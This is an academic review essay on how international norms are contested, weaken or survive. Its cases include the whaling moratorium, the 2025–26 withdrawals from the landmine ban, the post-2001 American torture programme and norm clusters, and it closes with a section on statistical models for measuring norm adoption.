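Japan's next actions are better evidence because they came after the theory was published. In 2019 Japan left the International Whaling Commission and openly resumed commercial whaling, as one would expect if it no longer accepted the norm. But it also ended its Antarctic hunt and limited its whaling to its own waters, so its departure did not simply lead to more whaling.

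### Why disputes turn from application to validity

*International Norm Disputes* (Zimmermann, Deitelhoff and colleagues, 2023) tested the argument on six cases. Four are contemporary: R2P, whaling, the prohibition of torture, and the duty, built into the International Criminal Court (ICC), to prosecute the worst international crimes. The other two are historical: the transatlantic slave trade and privateering, in which governments licensed private ships to seize enemy merchant vessels. The study found that norms tend to weaken when challengers contest the validity of their core claims, but tend to stay robust when the dispute concerns application and does not become permanent.

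The book also has a better answer to the circularity problem. According to Stimmer, it assesses robustness with four further indicators: acceptance in discussions and treaties, reactions to violations, compliance, and implementation in laws and policies. A norm could be fiercely attacked and still score well on all four, and such a case would count against the theory.

Six cases are too few to determine whether attacks on a norm's validity weaken it or result from its weakness, though. Governments may attack a norm's validity because they can see that it has already lost support.

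The explanation of why disputes radicalise has changed over time. In 2013 Deitelhoff and Zimmermann gave two reasons why the whaling dispute had radicalised. First, threats of sanctions and activists' attacks on whaling ships had made whaling a matter of national principle in countries where hardly anyone still made money from it. Second, the whaling commission had no body that could rule on what the moratorium required, so it had no way to settle small disputes.

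The ICC does not fit easily with the second part of that explanation, because interpreting the rules is a court's job. When it issued arrest warrants for Omar al-Bashir, then president of Sudan, some African governments openly defied it, and the court and its allies responded by insisting on their own interpretation of member states' obligations. Lesch, Zimmermann and Deitelhoff (2024), in *Contestation from Within*, found that the African challenge radicalised and spread to international criminal accountability more broadly, whereas the American challenge to the prohibition of torture did not spread. They attribute the difference mainly to hierarchy, since the ICC has much more authority over the governments it deals with than the committees that oversee human rights treaties do.

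Zimmermann and colleagues give a compatible explanation for their contemporary cases, in which disputes turned to validity when governments thought an international institution treated them unfairly. In the historical cases, the challengers' relative power mattered instead. The slave trade fits this explanation, since Britain, which turned against it in 1807, also had the strongest navy. But with two explanations for six cases, there is little evidence for either, and it would be hard to use them to predict whether the next dispute will radicalise.

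### Who decides what the core is?

To tell the two kinds of contestation apart, a researcher has to know what the norm's core is. Stimmer's main objection is that the researcher decides this, and so partly decides whether the norm is under threat. Zimmermann and colleagues call the distinction "muddy" in practice and accept that nobody can define a norm's core objectively.

Whether Norway challenged the validity of the whaling norm or disputed its application when it demanded a minke hunt depends on how the norm is defined. Norway challenged the norm if its core is "do not hunt whales for profit", but accepted it if the core is "do not hunt whales until we know that they can withstand it", because Norway argued that this condition had been met.

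Zimmermann and colleagues define a norm's core as whatever its addressees took it to be when they set the norm. Researchers can look this up, but the definition may give the wrong result for whaling, because in the 1980s the governments behind the moratorium presented it as temporary. On that definition, much of the argument about minke whales was about application, and only the broader claim of a right to use any natural resource challenged the norm's validity.

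Stimmer herself objects that the definition fixes a norm's core when governments first agree on it, although norms are incomplete at that point and acquire much of their meaning later, through use. She prefers to define the core as the applications that states have consistently agreed on, and she doesn't make it the main test of whether a norm has weakened. A fixed core does have the advantage that it can reveal when governments have weakened a norm together. If the norm meant whatever they currently agree that it means, it would look as strong as ever. To guard against this, Stimmer also records how many situations a norm covers and how many important states accept it.

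### Frames and claims

Stimmer's alternative starts from how people argue. Suppose a factory is poisoning a river in the country next door. The neighbour says that no state may allow serious environmental harm to spread across its borders, so the factory must close. The rule it invokes is the frame, and the action it demands is the claim. The four possible outcomes are that other governments accept both, only the frame, only the claim, or neither.

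| | Agreement on the claim | Disagreement on the claim |
|---|---|---|
| **Agreement on the frame** | Clarification | Recognition |
| **Disagreement on the frame** | Neglect | Impasse |

Stimmer's example of clarification is the American attack on Afghanistan in 2001. The United States said it was acting in self-defence against a government that sheltered al-Qaeda. It had made a similar argument when it bombed Libya in 1986, and many governments, including several of its allies, had objected. After the attacks of 11 September, nearly all governments approved of the American response or kept quiet, and the right of self-defence came to cover attacks on states that willingly harbour terrorists who have already struck. Clarifying one norm can narrow another, as this change somewhat narrowed the ban on using force.

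An example of recognition is the long dispute over the Security Council's list of terrorism suspects, whose assets governments must freeze. After some resistance, the Council accepted the European Court of Justice's view that people on the list have a right to due process. The Council and the court still disagree about what this requires. The Council offers an independent ombudsperson to review cases, but the court wants judges to review them.

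Libya in 2011 is Stimmer's example of neglect. No Security Council member voted against a no-fly zone, but members had different reasons. Supporters of R2P saw the zone as an application of the norm, while China reaffirmed its commitment to sovereignty and referred to Libya's special circumstances. China and Russia both cited the wishes of regional organisations.

Kosovo's declaration of independence from Serbia in 2008 led to an impasse. The United States recognised Kosovo and called it a unique case that set no precedent. Russia disagreed that the case was unique, invoked Serbia's territorial integrity and refused recognition.

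Stimmer argues that agreement on the frame is more durable than agreement on the claim. Krebs and Jackson, who studied policy debates, had thought the opposite, because a debate is largely over once everyone accepts what should be done. That is true of a single decision, but a norm also has to govern later decisions. When governments agree on the rule, each expects the others to apply it again, and the rule limits what any of them can plausibly demand.

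In a dispute over peacekeepers in Bosnia, for example, the United States wanted its soldiers to be exempt from prosecution by the ICC. It first relied on an article of the court's statute about states that had not joined. Other members of the Security Council insisted that the only article that applied was one that lets the Council grant immunity case by case for a year. The United States accepted that article but asked for automatic renewal every year. The others used the record of the negotiations to show that the article did not allow this. Because the United States had already accepted the article, it had to settle for one year of immunity.

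If states agree on an action but not on the norm that justifies it, their agreement creates no pressure to act the same way in later cases, because nobody knows which reason will count. When the UN Security Council turned to Syria, Russia argued that the overthrow of Gaddafi had gone well beyond the no-fly zone it had accepted in Libya. Deitelhoff and Zimmermann treat the Libyan debate as a dispute about how to apply an accepted norm, whereas Stimmer thinks the permanent members never agreed that the responsibility to protect (R2P) was the norm in question. The deadlock over Syria fits Stimmer's interpretation better, although Russia had an ally to protect in Damascus and might have used its veto anyway.

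A shared rule doesn't guarantee much if governments draw opposite conclusions from it. Before the invasion of Iraq in 2003, the permanent members of the Security Council all appealed to the same resolution, some to demand more weapons inspections and others to justify war. Stimmer's coding also counts Council abstentions, and sometimes silence, as agreement, though either may only mean that a government prefers to avoid a quarrel.

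### Four statements, coded twice

An invented example makes the two schemes easier to compare. An army is shelling a hospital, and nobody disputes the facts. Other governments say that the ban on attacking hospitals applies and that the shelling must stop at once. The table codes four possible replies from the army's government, on the assumption that only that government and its critics matter.

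| Reply | Application or validity? | Frame and claim |
|---|---|---|
| "The ban applies, but it calls for an inquiry, not an immediate halt." | Application | Frame accepted, claim disputed: recognition |
| "The ban covers civilian hospitals. This one treats soldiers, so we will go on." | Application, unless protecting wounded soldiers is part of the core | Both disputed: impasse |
| "Hospitals deserve protection, but rescuing our trapped garrison comes first, so we will go on." | Application or validity, depending on the coding rule | Both disputed: impasse |
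| "No such ban binds us. We will stop because the town has surrendered." | Validity | Frame disputed, claim accepted: neglect |

Under both schemes, the call for an inquiry is a mild dispute within an accepted ban, but the schemes differ on the military hospital. Deitelhoff and Zimmermann would see a question about the ban's limits, which might make the ban clearer. Stimmer would see a disagreement about the frame, because the dispute is over how to interpret a rule. Since the army also refuses to stop, the result in Stimmer's scheme is an impasse, the outcome that blurs a norm most. The difference matters less if the dispute is short, because Stimmer accepts that a brief impasse can lead to clarification.

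The reply about the garrison is the hardest to code. It accepts the ban in general but gives another duty priority in this case, so it seems to dispute when the ban applies. But according to Stimmer, when Zimmermann and colleagues coded debates on R2P, they counted statements that ranked another norm above R2P as validity contestation. A researcher who followed the definition and one who followed the coding rule could draw opposite conclusions about the norm's robustness from the same speech.

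The government that rejects the ban but stops shelling is contesting the ban's validity, so Deitelhoff and Zimmermann would expect the norm to weaken if others took the same view. Stimmer leaves the effect open because joint action without a shared reason is unstable and can lead to either an impasse or real agreement.

Stimmer's scheme depends less on a researcher's idea of the core, but the researcher still has to decide how specifically to describe the frame. In the example, the army that wants to rescue its garrison accepts the frame if it is "hospitals deserve protection", but rejects it if it is "armies must not attack hospitals, whatever the military need".

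### The withdrawals from the landmine ban

The same problem arises with the ban on anti-personnel mines. Members of the 1997 Ottawa treaty promise never, under any circumstances, to use, make, stockpile or transfer them. In March 2025 the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland jointly recommended leaving. They cited the threat from Russia and asked for "flexibility and freedom of choice" for their forces (Polish Ministry of National Defence, *Statement by the Estonian, Latvian, Lithuanian, and Polish Ministers of Defence*, 2025). Finland decided to leave soon afterwards. All five have now left, and Poland's withdrawal was the last to take effect, on 20 February 2026 (Global Rift, *The Ottawa Treaty at 29*, 2026). The treaty had 166 members before these withdrawals, which Abramson describes as the largest number of exits from any humanitarian disarmament treaty (*Countries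 Leave Mine Ban Treaty*, 2026).

A state that leaves the treaty has to explain its reasons, and each of the five did so in writing. Estonia's explanation sounds most like a claim to an exception. In its note, the United Nations' *Estonia* (2025), Estonia describes "exceptional circumstances" and a "limited and proportionate response", and says that the treaty's humanitarian objectives are still relevant. In the United Nations' *Poland* (2025), Poland expresses "deep regret" at withdrawing from a treaty that it still calls vital. It complains that enemies could exploit its "legal and moral restraint", and so concedes that there was a moral reason for restraint.

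The other explanations do more to defend the weapon. In the United Nations' *Lithuania* (2025), Lithuania called mines "important tools for conventional warfare" and listed their uses, including psychological pressure on enemy soldiers, though it also reaffirmed the treaty's humanitarian objectives. In the United Nations' *Latvia* (2025), Latvia argued that no alternative can replace what mines add to its defences. The United Nations' *Finland* (2025) contains the shortest explanation, which discusses only defence, not the harm that mines do. However, the Finnish Foreign Ministry's *Finland presented the instrument of withdrawal from the Ottawa Anti-Personnel Landmines Convention* (2025) promised continued support for the treaty's humanitarian goals.

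Whether the withdrawals contest the norm's validity depends on what its core is. If the core is the aim of ending the suffering that mines cause, at least four of the five withdrawing states affirmed it or something close to it in their official notices, and they dispute only what it requires of a country next to Russia. But opponents of the withdrawals also appeal to that aim. Handicap International's *Joint Civil Society Statement on Ukraine's Unlawful Suspension* (2025) quotes it from the treaty's preamble and says that the withdrawals contradict it. Defining the core as this aim therefore doesn't help distinguish the two sides.

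The prohibition itself is a better candidate for the norm's core. In the 1997 negotiations, the United States asked for an exception for the Korean peninsula and the other governments refused, so the norm's founders had considered a country facing a heavily armed neighbour and decided that the ban should still apply. By Zimmermann and colleagues' definition, "no exceptions" therefore belongs to the core, and all five governments have rejected it. Their withdrawals go further than an exception, although the governments use the language of one. An exception would end when the danger did and leave the rest of the rule in place, whereas the withdrawals have no end date and also free the five to make and stockpile mines in peacetime.

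The five seem to want a ban that depends on what the enemy does. In Geneva in June 2025, Estonia (2025) argued that a ban that binds only one side may deprive a country of a means of defence without sparing it from enemy mines. Governments attached similar conditions to the ban on gas, but in that case fear of retaliation helped to keep armies from using it. A defender's mines threaten an attacker only if it invades, so fear of retaliation would do much less to support a conditional ban on mines.

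Under Stimmer's scheme, the withdrawals look like an impasse. The five withdrawing states put national defence first, while their critics put the ban first, and they disagree about whether to keep mines. Coding the treaty's withdrawal clause instead of the ban gives a different result, because the clause gives members a right to leave and the other members did not deny that right. The other members' final report in December 2025 expressed "regret" and called the withdrawals a setback. New Zealand, speaking also for Brazil, Colombia, Mexico and Panama, called this wording too weak.

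In July 2025, Ukraine told the United Nations in a single sentence, reproduced in the United Nations' *Ukraine* (2025), that it was suspending the treaty. The Lieber Institute's *Ukraine's Suspension of the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention* (2026) interprets this as an attempt to restore reciprocity with Russia, which never joined and has used mines extensively. A wartime suspension is much closer to a claimed exception than a permanent withdrawal is, so Deitelhoff and Zimmermann's theory suggests that it should threaten the norm less. But the other members reacted more firmly to it than to permanent withdrawals. They declared that the treaty does not allow suspension, and Norwegian People's Aid's *States Parties Affirm* lists Norway, Austria, Belgium, Switzerland, New Zealand and Colombia among those that formally objected.

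The members had good reason to object to the suspension, since the treaty bars a country at war from leaving until the war is over. If any member could suspend the treaty as soon as fighting began, the ban would apply only in peacetime, when few countries want to lay mines. The members' reaction has clarified the rule for everyone else, but by Stimmer's definition the matter is not settled until Ukraine accepts their judgment, and Ukraine did not attend the meeting.

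States' conduct will be a better guide than their official explanations. Abramson reports that Finland, Lithuania and Poland planned to start producing mines, and that in December 2025 the American defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, lifted the geographical limits on American use of mines. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) reports new use, production and acquisition of mines, and at least 6,929 casualties in 2025, the most since 2020. The withdrawals cannot explain that figure, because none took effect before 27 December 2025.

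The next test of the ban is whether other threatened countries leave too. Norway borders Russia and has stayed. Mines may be less useful on its short Arctic border than in Poland or Lithuania, but its decision is still better evidence that the ban is robust than the continued membership of a country that faces no threat.

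## Whether a norm has eroded: the prohibition of torture under rival indicators

After the attacks of September 2001, the United States tortured prisoners in secret and denied doing so. Unlike the five governments that announced in writing that they were leaving the landmine treaty, it stayed in every treaty it had joined that bans torture. In 2009 McKeown called the result the "slow death" of the norm. Researchers disagreed in several later studies, partly over the facts and partly over which facts should count as evidence.

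### Three sets of indicators

Since 2019, Deitelhoff and Zimmermann have judged a norm's robustness by concordance, third-party reactions, compliance, and implementation in laws and institutions. Schmidt and Sikkink (2019) applied these four indicators to torture in *Breaking the Ban?*, but they count belief in the legitimacy of the bodies that monitor a norm as part of concordance, and under implementation they also ask whether laws lead to enforcement.

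Ben-Josef Hirsch and Dixon (2021), in *Conceptualizing and assessing norm strength in International Relations*, define norm strength as the extent of collective expectations related to a principled idea. They use only two indicators, international concordance with the idea and its international institutionalisation, and assess both from the reports and responses of international organisations and NGOs. Leaving out compliance avoids the circularity problem, but a norm that most governments break could still be rated as strong.

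The method has been tried on two norms for countries emerging from war or dictatorship. Legal accountability, the expectation that courts will try those responsible for atrocities, became a norm in the early 1990s and is now strong. Truth-seeking, the expectation that a country will establish what happened, emerged later and is still weak.

Simmons and Jo consider how varied a norm's supporters are. They examine the beliefs, words and acts of governments, international organisations, courts, NGOs, ordinary people and even rebel groups, which have the most reason to resist rules on how to fight. They compare a norm's supporters to an investment portfolio. If all the supporters were neighbouring countries prone to rebellion, one wave of uprisings might lead every one of them to abandon a ban on war crimes. Varied support also makes it harder to dismiss a norm as one culture's preference, and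 if one institution fails to defend the norm, another may step in.

### What the wider search found

Simmons and Jo applied this to international criminal law, whose core is that individuals must answer for genocide, war crimes and crimes against humanity. That principle is close to the accountability norm that Ben-Josef Hirsch and Dixon rate as strong.

The evidence from governments' actions is mixed. The Security Council created the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia unanimously in 1993, although Russia was close to Serbia. In 2014, 58 states sponsored a resolution to refer Syria to the ICC, but nearly 70 percent of them were European, and Russia and China vetoed it. The American campaign for agreements to shield Americans from the court is more informative, because refusing to sign meant annoying Washington. Court members with a strong rule of law tended to refuse.

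People viewed the court more favourably than their governments' conduct might suggest. In a 2005 Gallup poll in 67 countries, about 45 percent of respondents supported the court and 13 percent viewed it negatively, though many knew little about it. In Kenya, whose president the court had charged, 61 percent of those surveyed agreed that its prosecutions were important for fighting impunity. But support reached 87 percent among the Luo, who mostly opposed the president, and was between 34 and 44 percent among the Kikuyu and Kalenjin, who mostly supported him. The answers evidently reflected opinions of the president as well as of the norm.

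About 60 of some 300 rebel groups active between 1980 and 2015 had made commitments related to humanitarian law, which Simmons and Jo take as a sign of the norm's breadth. But about four in five groups had made none, and a group that wants foreign recognition has a motive to sign commitments regardless of what it believes.

Simmons and Jo conclude that the core norms are robust but that actors still dispute how and where to apply them, perhaps increasingly. The two methods therefore agree on the core, though the wider search also shows that support is worryingly concentrated in Europe. However, Simmons and Jo say that the weight of each group should vary with the issue, so two careful scholars could reach different verdicts from the same evidence.

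### The American interrogation programme

The United Nations convention against torture defines torture as the intentional infliction of severe physical or mental pain, by officials or with their consent, for purposes such as obtaining information. The convention allows no exceptions, even in war. The United States helped draft it, and in 1999 told the convention's monitoring committee that "no exceptional circumstances may be invoked as a justification of torture."

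From late 2001 to early 2009 the CIA ran a secret programme to seize, detain and interrogate terrorism suspects. It held at least 119 people, with the active help of forty foreign governments. Between August 2002 and September 2003, government lawyers wrote memoranda to protect the officials involved. They argued that the Geneva Conventions did not cover the war in Afghanistan and that the president could override the laws against torture. The best-known memorandum, signed by Jay Bybee in August 2002, also narrowed the definition of torture to exclude many brutal techniques. Physical pain qualified only if it was the kind that accompanies organ failure or death, and mental suffering only if it lasted for months or years.

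American officials said publicly that the United States does not torture. After the Bybee memorandum leaked in June 2004, the Justice Department withdrew it. In 2005 Condoleezza Rice, the secretary of state, said that her government did not "permit, tolerate, or condone torture under any circumstances". President Bush admitted in September 2006 that the CIA had secret prisons and used an "alternative set of procedures", which he refused to call torture. The CIA kept using these procedures until late 2007. On taking office in January 2009, President Obama ordered the secret prisons closed and limited all American interrogators to the methods in the Army Field Manual. Congress made that limit law in 2015.

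Schmidt and Sikkink call the policy covert validity contestation, because the norm's core allows no exceptions and the lawyers were creating one. The memoranda nonetheless look like a dispute over the norm's application, since they discuss what counts as torture and who is protected.

The table applies the three sets of indicators to the torture ban. Neither Ben-Josef Hirsch and Dixon nor Simmons and Jo scored the ban separately, so the entries for their indicators only illustrate how one might do it.

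| Indicator | Before the programme | 2001–2008 | 2009–2018 | By 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concordance (Deitelhoff and Zimmermann; Ben-Josef Hirsch and Dixon) | Over 120 parties to the convention, seven with serious reservations | More states join; Washington denies that it tortures | 162 parties by 2017, with more opting out of monitoring | Over 170 parties |
| Third-party reactions (Deitelhoff and Zimmermann) | Few objections to other states' reservations | European protests and inquiries; some allies limit cooperation, others help the CIA | Italy convicts 23 Americans; the European Court of Human Rights rules against CIA partners | UN experts and NGOs criticise American transfers of prisoners to El Salvador |
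| Compliance (Deitelhoff and Zimmermann) | Torture common, and rising in the 1980s | Flat worldwide; worse in the United States and among its active partners | CIA programme ends; torture still common elsewhere | NGOs report torture of the transferred prisoners |
| Implementation (Deitelhoff and Zimmermann) | American law makes torture a crime; weak enforcement in many countries | Memoranda undercut American law | American rules restored; no senior official tried | American limits on interrogation still law; sanctions on ICC judges |
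| Institutionalisation (Ben-Josef Hirsch and Dixon) | Global and regional treaties, with a monitoring committee | New protocol on prison inspections | 117 states have a standing invitation to UN investigators | Treaty bodies still in place |
| Variety of support (Simmons and Jo) | Broad among governments and NGOs | American opinion shifts towards torture; NGOs and European courts resist | Polls suggest most Americans accept torture in some cases | An American military judge excludes a confession obtained through torture |

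### Reading the evidence

Concordance held up well. No state left the convention or either of the two regional treaties against torture. The one bad sign is that ten of the forty or so countries that joined the convention after 2000 refused to recognise its committee's authority, compared with five of the more than 120 that joined earlier. The American example may have encouraged them, but latecomers would be expected to make more reservations anyway, because willing states usually join a treaty first. Twenty-six countries also lodged formal objections to reservations after 2000, which hardly any had done before.

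To study other governments' reactions, Schmidt and Sikkink read American diplomatic cables that Wikileaks had published. These are good evidence because officials had less reason to pose in private. Dutch officials raised the prisoners at Guantánamo Bay in every bilateral discussion of human rights from August 2002 to August 2003. Fears that a prisoner captured by Dutch troops might end up there delayed the troops' deployment to Afghanistan for nearly two and a half years. The Netherlands, Britain, Canada and Denmark signed their own agreements with the Afghan government to keep access to the prisoners they handed over. Finland held up an extradition treaty until 2007.

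These reactions had negative consequences. Yet Poland and Romania had hosted some of the secret prisons, and the European Union issued no public statement on the prisons until December 2006, after Bush had admitted that they existed. The leaked cables include none classified as top secret, the level one would expect for cables about helping the CIA, so they may make the allies look more principled than they were.

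Fear of the courts explains much of the resistance. An Irish official warned in 2004 that if an aircraft carrying prisoners stopped at Shannon airport, his government might itself be violating the torture conventions. Schmidt and Sikkink argue that governments resisted mainly when they expected that courts or voters might hold officials to account.

Other governments used the American example to deflect criticism of their own abuses. After an alleged coup attempt in 2006, the Gambian authorities held at least 28 people incommunicado and tortured some of them. The speaker of the national assembly told an American official that the world had changed since the attacks of 2001, and compared Gambia's policies to those at Guantánamo. China, Iran, North Korea, Syria and Cuba instead accused the United States of hypocrisy, which affirmed the ban without requiring anything of them.

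To measure compliance, Schmidt and Sikkink used the CIRI data, which score each country's use of torture each year from 0 to 2 based on reports by Amnesty International and the US State Department. The world average was roughly flat after 2000. But the forty governments that actively helped the CIA came to torture more than the rest, although the two groups had not differed significantly before 2001. Schmidt and Sikkink think the more likely explanation is that working with the CIA signalled to governments that they could torture, rather than that publicity led to more reporting of abuse among the helpers. The Council of Europe's 2007 report exposed European governments, but the jump in recorded torture in 2006 and 2007 came almost entirely from outside Europe.

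They may be right, but governments facing growing armed movements may have been both more eager to help the CIA and more likely to torture anyway. The comparison can't rule this out, because the threat could have grown after 2001 even where earlier scores were equal. The democracies among the forty did not get worse, which suggests that domestic institutions mattered more than contact with the CIA.

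The prohibition looks strongest when judged by implementation. The number of states that had issued a standing invitation to United Nations human rights investigators rose from two in 1999 to 94 by 2011. By then, a new protocol allowing inspections of prisons had 61 members. However, issuing an invitation is easy, and these counts don't show what investigators found.

Whether the norm against torture appears to have eroded thus depends heavily on whether the indicators include conduct. On Ben-Josef Hirsch and Dixon's two indicators, the norm hardly weakened and may even have strengthened. On Deitelhoff and Zimmermann's four, concordance and implementation held, but compliance fell among the CIA's partners and reactions to violations were divided. Simmons and Jo's approach would show broad support abroad and a serious loss of support among the American public.

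The record for 2025 is also mixed. In March the United States flew more than 200 Venezuelans to a maximum-security prison in El Salvador, where guards tortured them, according to Human Rights Watch and the Central American group Cristosal. The Convention against Torture forbids sending people to a country where there are substantial grounds for believing that they will be tortured. American officials justified the transfers by calling the men gang members, but did not argue that torturing them would be lawful. In April a military judge at Guantánamo threw out the confession of Ammar al-Baluchi, a defendant in the September 11 case, ruling that it was the product of torture.

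Punishment for torture has become less likely. Schmidt and Sikkink had hoped that an ICC investigation of crimes in Afghanistan, including torture by Americans, would strengthen the norm. The court authorised the investigation in 2020, but the prosecutor set the American part aside a year later. In June 2025 the United States imposed sanctions on two of the judges who had authorised it. At the start of 2026 the treaties banning torture were still intact, but the legal risk that had made allies careful twenty years earlier had diminished.

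### Slow death, or change?

McKeown proposed a reverse phase for Finnemore and Sikkink's norm life cycle, in which even an internalised norm can lose its hold. Duck of Minerva's *death to norms* (2012) credits McKeown with this idea under the name "norm regress". McKeown's example was the American revision of the torture ban. The philosopher Christopher Kutz later argued that the norm was probably dead in American policy. According to *How Norms Die* (2014), a reply to Kutz in Ethics & International Affairs, the best evidence for his claim was opinion polls showing that most Americans accepted torture in some cases.

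The norm against torture could be disappearing among American voters and officials while persisting among governments. Schmidt and Sikkink find much the same pattern, with weaker support inside the United States but no collapse elsewhere. This distinction resolves much of the disagreement about whether the norm has eroded.

Percy and Sandholtz go further and reject the diagnosis of death almost everywhere. They understand "die" to mean "cease to exist in any form", and argue that three other processes account for nearly all the supposed deaths. The examples here are illustrations:

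- A norm becomes obsolete when the situations it governs no longer arise or matter. Medieval customs for ransoming captured knights lapsed when armies stopped fighting that way.
- A norm is replaced when another takes over its function. The duty to declare war matters less now that the United Nations Charter restricts force itself and requires states to report acts of self-defence.
- A norm is modified when its scope or exceptions change, as the right of self-defence did after 2001.

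Modification can strengthen a norm. In *From Norm Violations to Norm Development* (2023), Lesch argues that violations develop norms through the way international institutions deal with them. In 2012, for example, the European Court of Human Rights held that a CIA team's treatment of Khaled El-Masri at Skopje airport amounted to torture, which made the ban a little more definite. But modification can also strip a norm of its substance, as the Bybee definition would have done if other governments had accepted it. In Percy and Sandholtz's terms, the norm would then count as modified, though it would protect prisoners no better than a dead one.

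García Iommi (2019), in *Norm internalisation revisited*, uses nearly the same three processes but calls them regression and adds this to the life cycle as a fourth stage. The different labels can make one account sound reassuring and the other alarming, though both describe the same kind of change.

### Mercenaries and submarines

Diana Panke and Ulrich Petersohn, who study why norms disappear, contributed the debate's other main cases when they concluded that the norms against using mercenaries and against unrestricted submarine warfare had died or were dying. As Simmons and Jo summarise their argument, a norm degenerates when non-compliance becomes the rule rather than the exception, and unpunished violations trigger this. In later work on six security norms, summarised by Dal Mastio and Panizza (2026) in *Norms*, Panke and Petersohn found that the outcome depends on how strong the challengers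 are compared with the defenders, how deeply institutions embed the norm, and how precise the norm is.

The main naval powers broke the submarine rule on a huge scale in the Second World War, which seems to clearly support Panke and Petersohn's view of it. The aftermath is harder to interpret. In 1946 the Nuremberg tribunal found that the German admiral Karl Dönitz had breached the law of submarine warfare. It did not base his sentence on those breaches, partly because Admiral Chester Nimitz had confirmed that the United States fought the same way in the Pacific. Nobody was punished for the violation, which by their criterion should erode a norm. But the judges still called it a violation, which they would have had no reason to do if the norm had ceased to exist. Few navies have since had both the motive and the means to repeat it, so the lack of violations on that scale is weak evidence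 either way.

The dispute over mercenaries depends more on how the norm is defined. Governments have hired armed contractors in large numbers since the 1990s and have rarely faced consequences. If the norm forbids paying outsiders to fight, it has eroded badly, but if it forbids hiring fighters who answer to no accepted authority, states have modified it by distinguishing regulated companies from mercenaries. In 2008, seventeen states endorsed the Montreux Document, which sets out legal duties and good practices for private military companies. Their endorsement suggests that governments still care who fights for money. But the distinction benefits the governments that hire these companies, and a critic could fairly say they drew it to permit their own conduct.

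### Could "norms rarely die" be wrong?

Percy and Sandholtz accept that a norm dies when the area of social life it regulates disappears, along with the surrounding rules. But this exception leaves very little that could count against their view. As long as the area survives, some later rule will nearly always apply to it, and a scholar can call that rule a replacement for the old one or a modified version of it.

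Replacement is the most troublesome category because the new norm may be the opposite of the old one. States once accepted that a victor could keep conquered territory and now accept that it may not, so nothing of the old norm remains. If governments one day agreed that officials should torture terrorists, that norm would likewise replace the ban on torture.

A fair test would have to fix the description of the norm before looking at what became of it. The claim would then face a counterexample if all of the following were true:

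- the situations that the norm governed still arise;
- actors openly do what it forbade, or omit what it required;
- they offer no denial, excuse or claimed exception;
- others do not object when they have the chance;
- no later norm makes substantially the same demand.

The salute that England once demanded at sea may be an example of a norm that disappeared. In the seventeenth century, England insisted that foreign ships lower their flags or topsails to its warships in the waters it claimed, and the Dutch conceded the salute in treaties after wars in which it had been a grievance. The demand lapsed by the early nineteenth century. Foreign vessels still meet warships in the Channel, but nobody expects them to acknowledge English sovereignty. One could object that the norm survives in the modern courtesy of dipping a flag, or that few states ever accepted it as right. The first objection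 shows how easily one can find a descendant for any norm that disappears.

To say that norms "rarely" die also requires a count of the norms that might have died. Percy and Sandholtz studied four that other scholars had called dead or dying, which in one way makes their cases a demanding test of the claim. But scholars write about norms that still attract attention, and a norm that vanished completely leaves little to study, so a set of well-known cases will overstate how often norms survive.

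The prohibition of torture would clearly be dead if governments openly defended torture, other governments stayed silent, and courts knowingly accepted evidence obtained through it. The American programme fell far short of that. Signs that the prohibition had weakened severely but survived would be easier to find and more useful to look for. One such sign would be allies no longer asking where a prisoner is being taken.

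### Support from neighbouring norms

Percy and Sandholtz's best argument is that scholars who declare a norm dead have usually examined it in isolation. Lantis and Wunderlich (2018), in *Resiliency dynamics of norm clusters*, study norm clusters, which they define as collections of aligned but distinct norms at the centre of a regime (an organised body of international rules). Norms in a cluster are better protected from challenges if they fit together well and if institutions and law support them. Lantis and Wunderlich use "robustness" for a single norm and "resiliency" for the whole cluster.

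Nuclear disarmament belongs to the cluster of norms around the Non-Proliferation Treaty, while the ban on assassinating foreign adversaries belongs to no such regime. Disagreement over disarmament helped to wreck the treaty's review conference in 2015, and two years later frustrated governments adopted a separate treaty banning nuclear weapons. Even so, the new treaty's preamble called the older one a cornerstone. Only the United States had clearly renounced assassination, and it had done so by executive order. A president can reinterpret such an order, as American governments did when they began killing suspected terrorists with drones.

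The comparison supports the idea but can't show that it alone explains the difference, because the two norms differ in many other ways. Disarmament also requires little of states on any given day, so the nuclear powers can continue to endorse it while keeping their weapons. A norm can therefore belong to a resilient cluster and still have little effect on what states do.

Related rules help protect the ban on torture. They include the Geneva Conventions, the ban on cruel treatment short of torture, the rule against sending prisoners to countries that torture, and ordinary criminal law. The Bush administration's lawyers had to get around several of these, and each attempt gave critics another text to cite. Even when the lawyers got around one rule, others still applied. An Italian court convicted 23 Americans of kidnapping because CIA officers had seized an Egyptian suspect on a street in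 Milan, which was a crime regardless of anyone's views on interrogation. A Spanish court overturned a sentence because it rested on evidence from American interrogations.

Damage to one norm can also spread to others in its cluster. The idea that some prisoners were "illegal combatants" outside the Geneva Conventions began as an argument about their legal status. A European official reported in 2004 that Sudan had borrowed it to justify its own conduct. A scorer who wants early warning of erosion should therefore watch related norms as well, and score each one separately. A total for the whole cluster could stay high even as the norm that protects the prisoner eroded.

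## Statistical estimates of norm adoption

Schmidt and Sikkink read leaked cables to learn how a handful of governments reacted to American torture. Nobody can do that for every country over several decades, so researchers tracking a norm worldwide need something they can count. The simplest choice is a single law or vote.

A single law is a poor measure of how far a country has adopted a norm. In 2017 neither the Czech Republic nor Saudi Arabia allowed same-sex marriage, but the Czech Republic had registered partnerships, while Saudi Arabia could execute men for having sex with each other. Using the legality of gay sex instead has the same problem, because it groups Russia, which fined people for "propaganda" about homosexuality, with the Netherlands. A single vote on a resolution is also too crude a measure, and the number of countries in favor depends on the wording, as it did with the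 resolutions on Ukraine.

Researchers who combine several laws into one measure have to decide how much each should count. A latent variable model estimates this from the data. The latent variable is a quantity that researchers cannot observe directly, in this case how far a country has adopted a norm. The method, called item response theory, comes from educational testing, where examiners infer a pupil's ability from the answers to easy and hard questions, and here the laws take the place of the questions.

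### From laws to a score

Girard (2020), in *Reconciling the Theoretical and Empirical Study of International Norms*, adapted the method to norms. The model gives the probability that a country has a particular policy:

*P(y = 1) = F(α + βθ)*

Here y is 1 if the country has the policy and 0 if it does not, and θ is the country's degree of adoption. α is how easy the policy is to adopt, and β is how sharply it separates countries with a high θ from countries with a low θ. F is the logistic function, F(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which turns any number into a probability.

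In this invented example, β is 1.5 for both laws.

| | Country at θ = 1 | Country at θ = −1 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of having an easy law (α = 1) | 0.92 | 0.38 |
| Probability of having a hard law (α = −1) | 0.62 | 0.08 |

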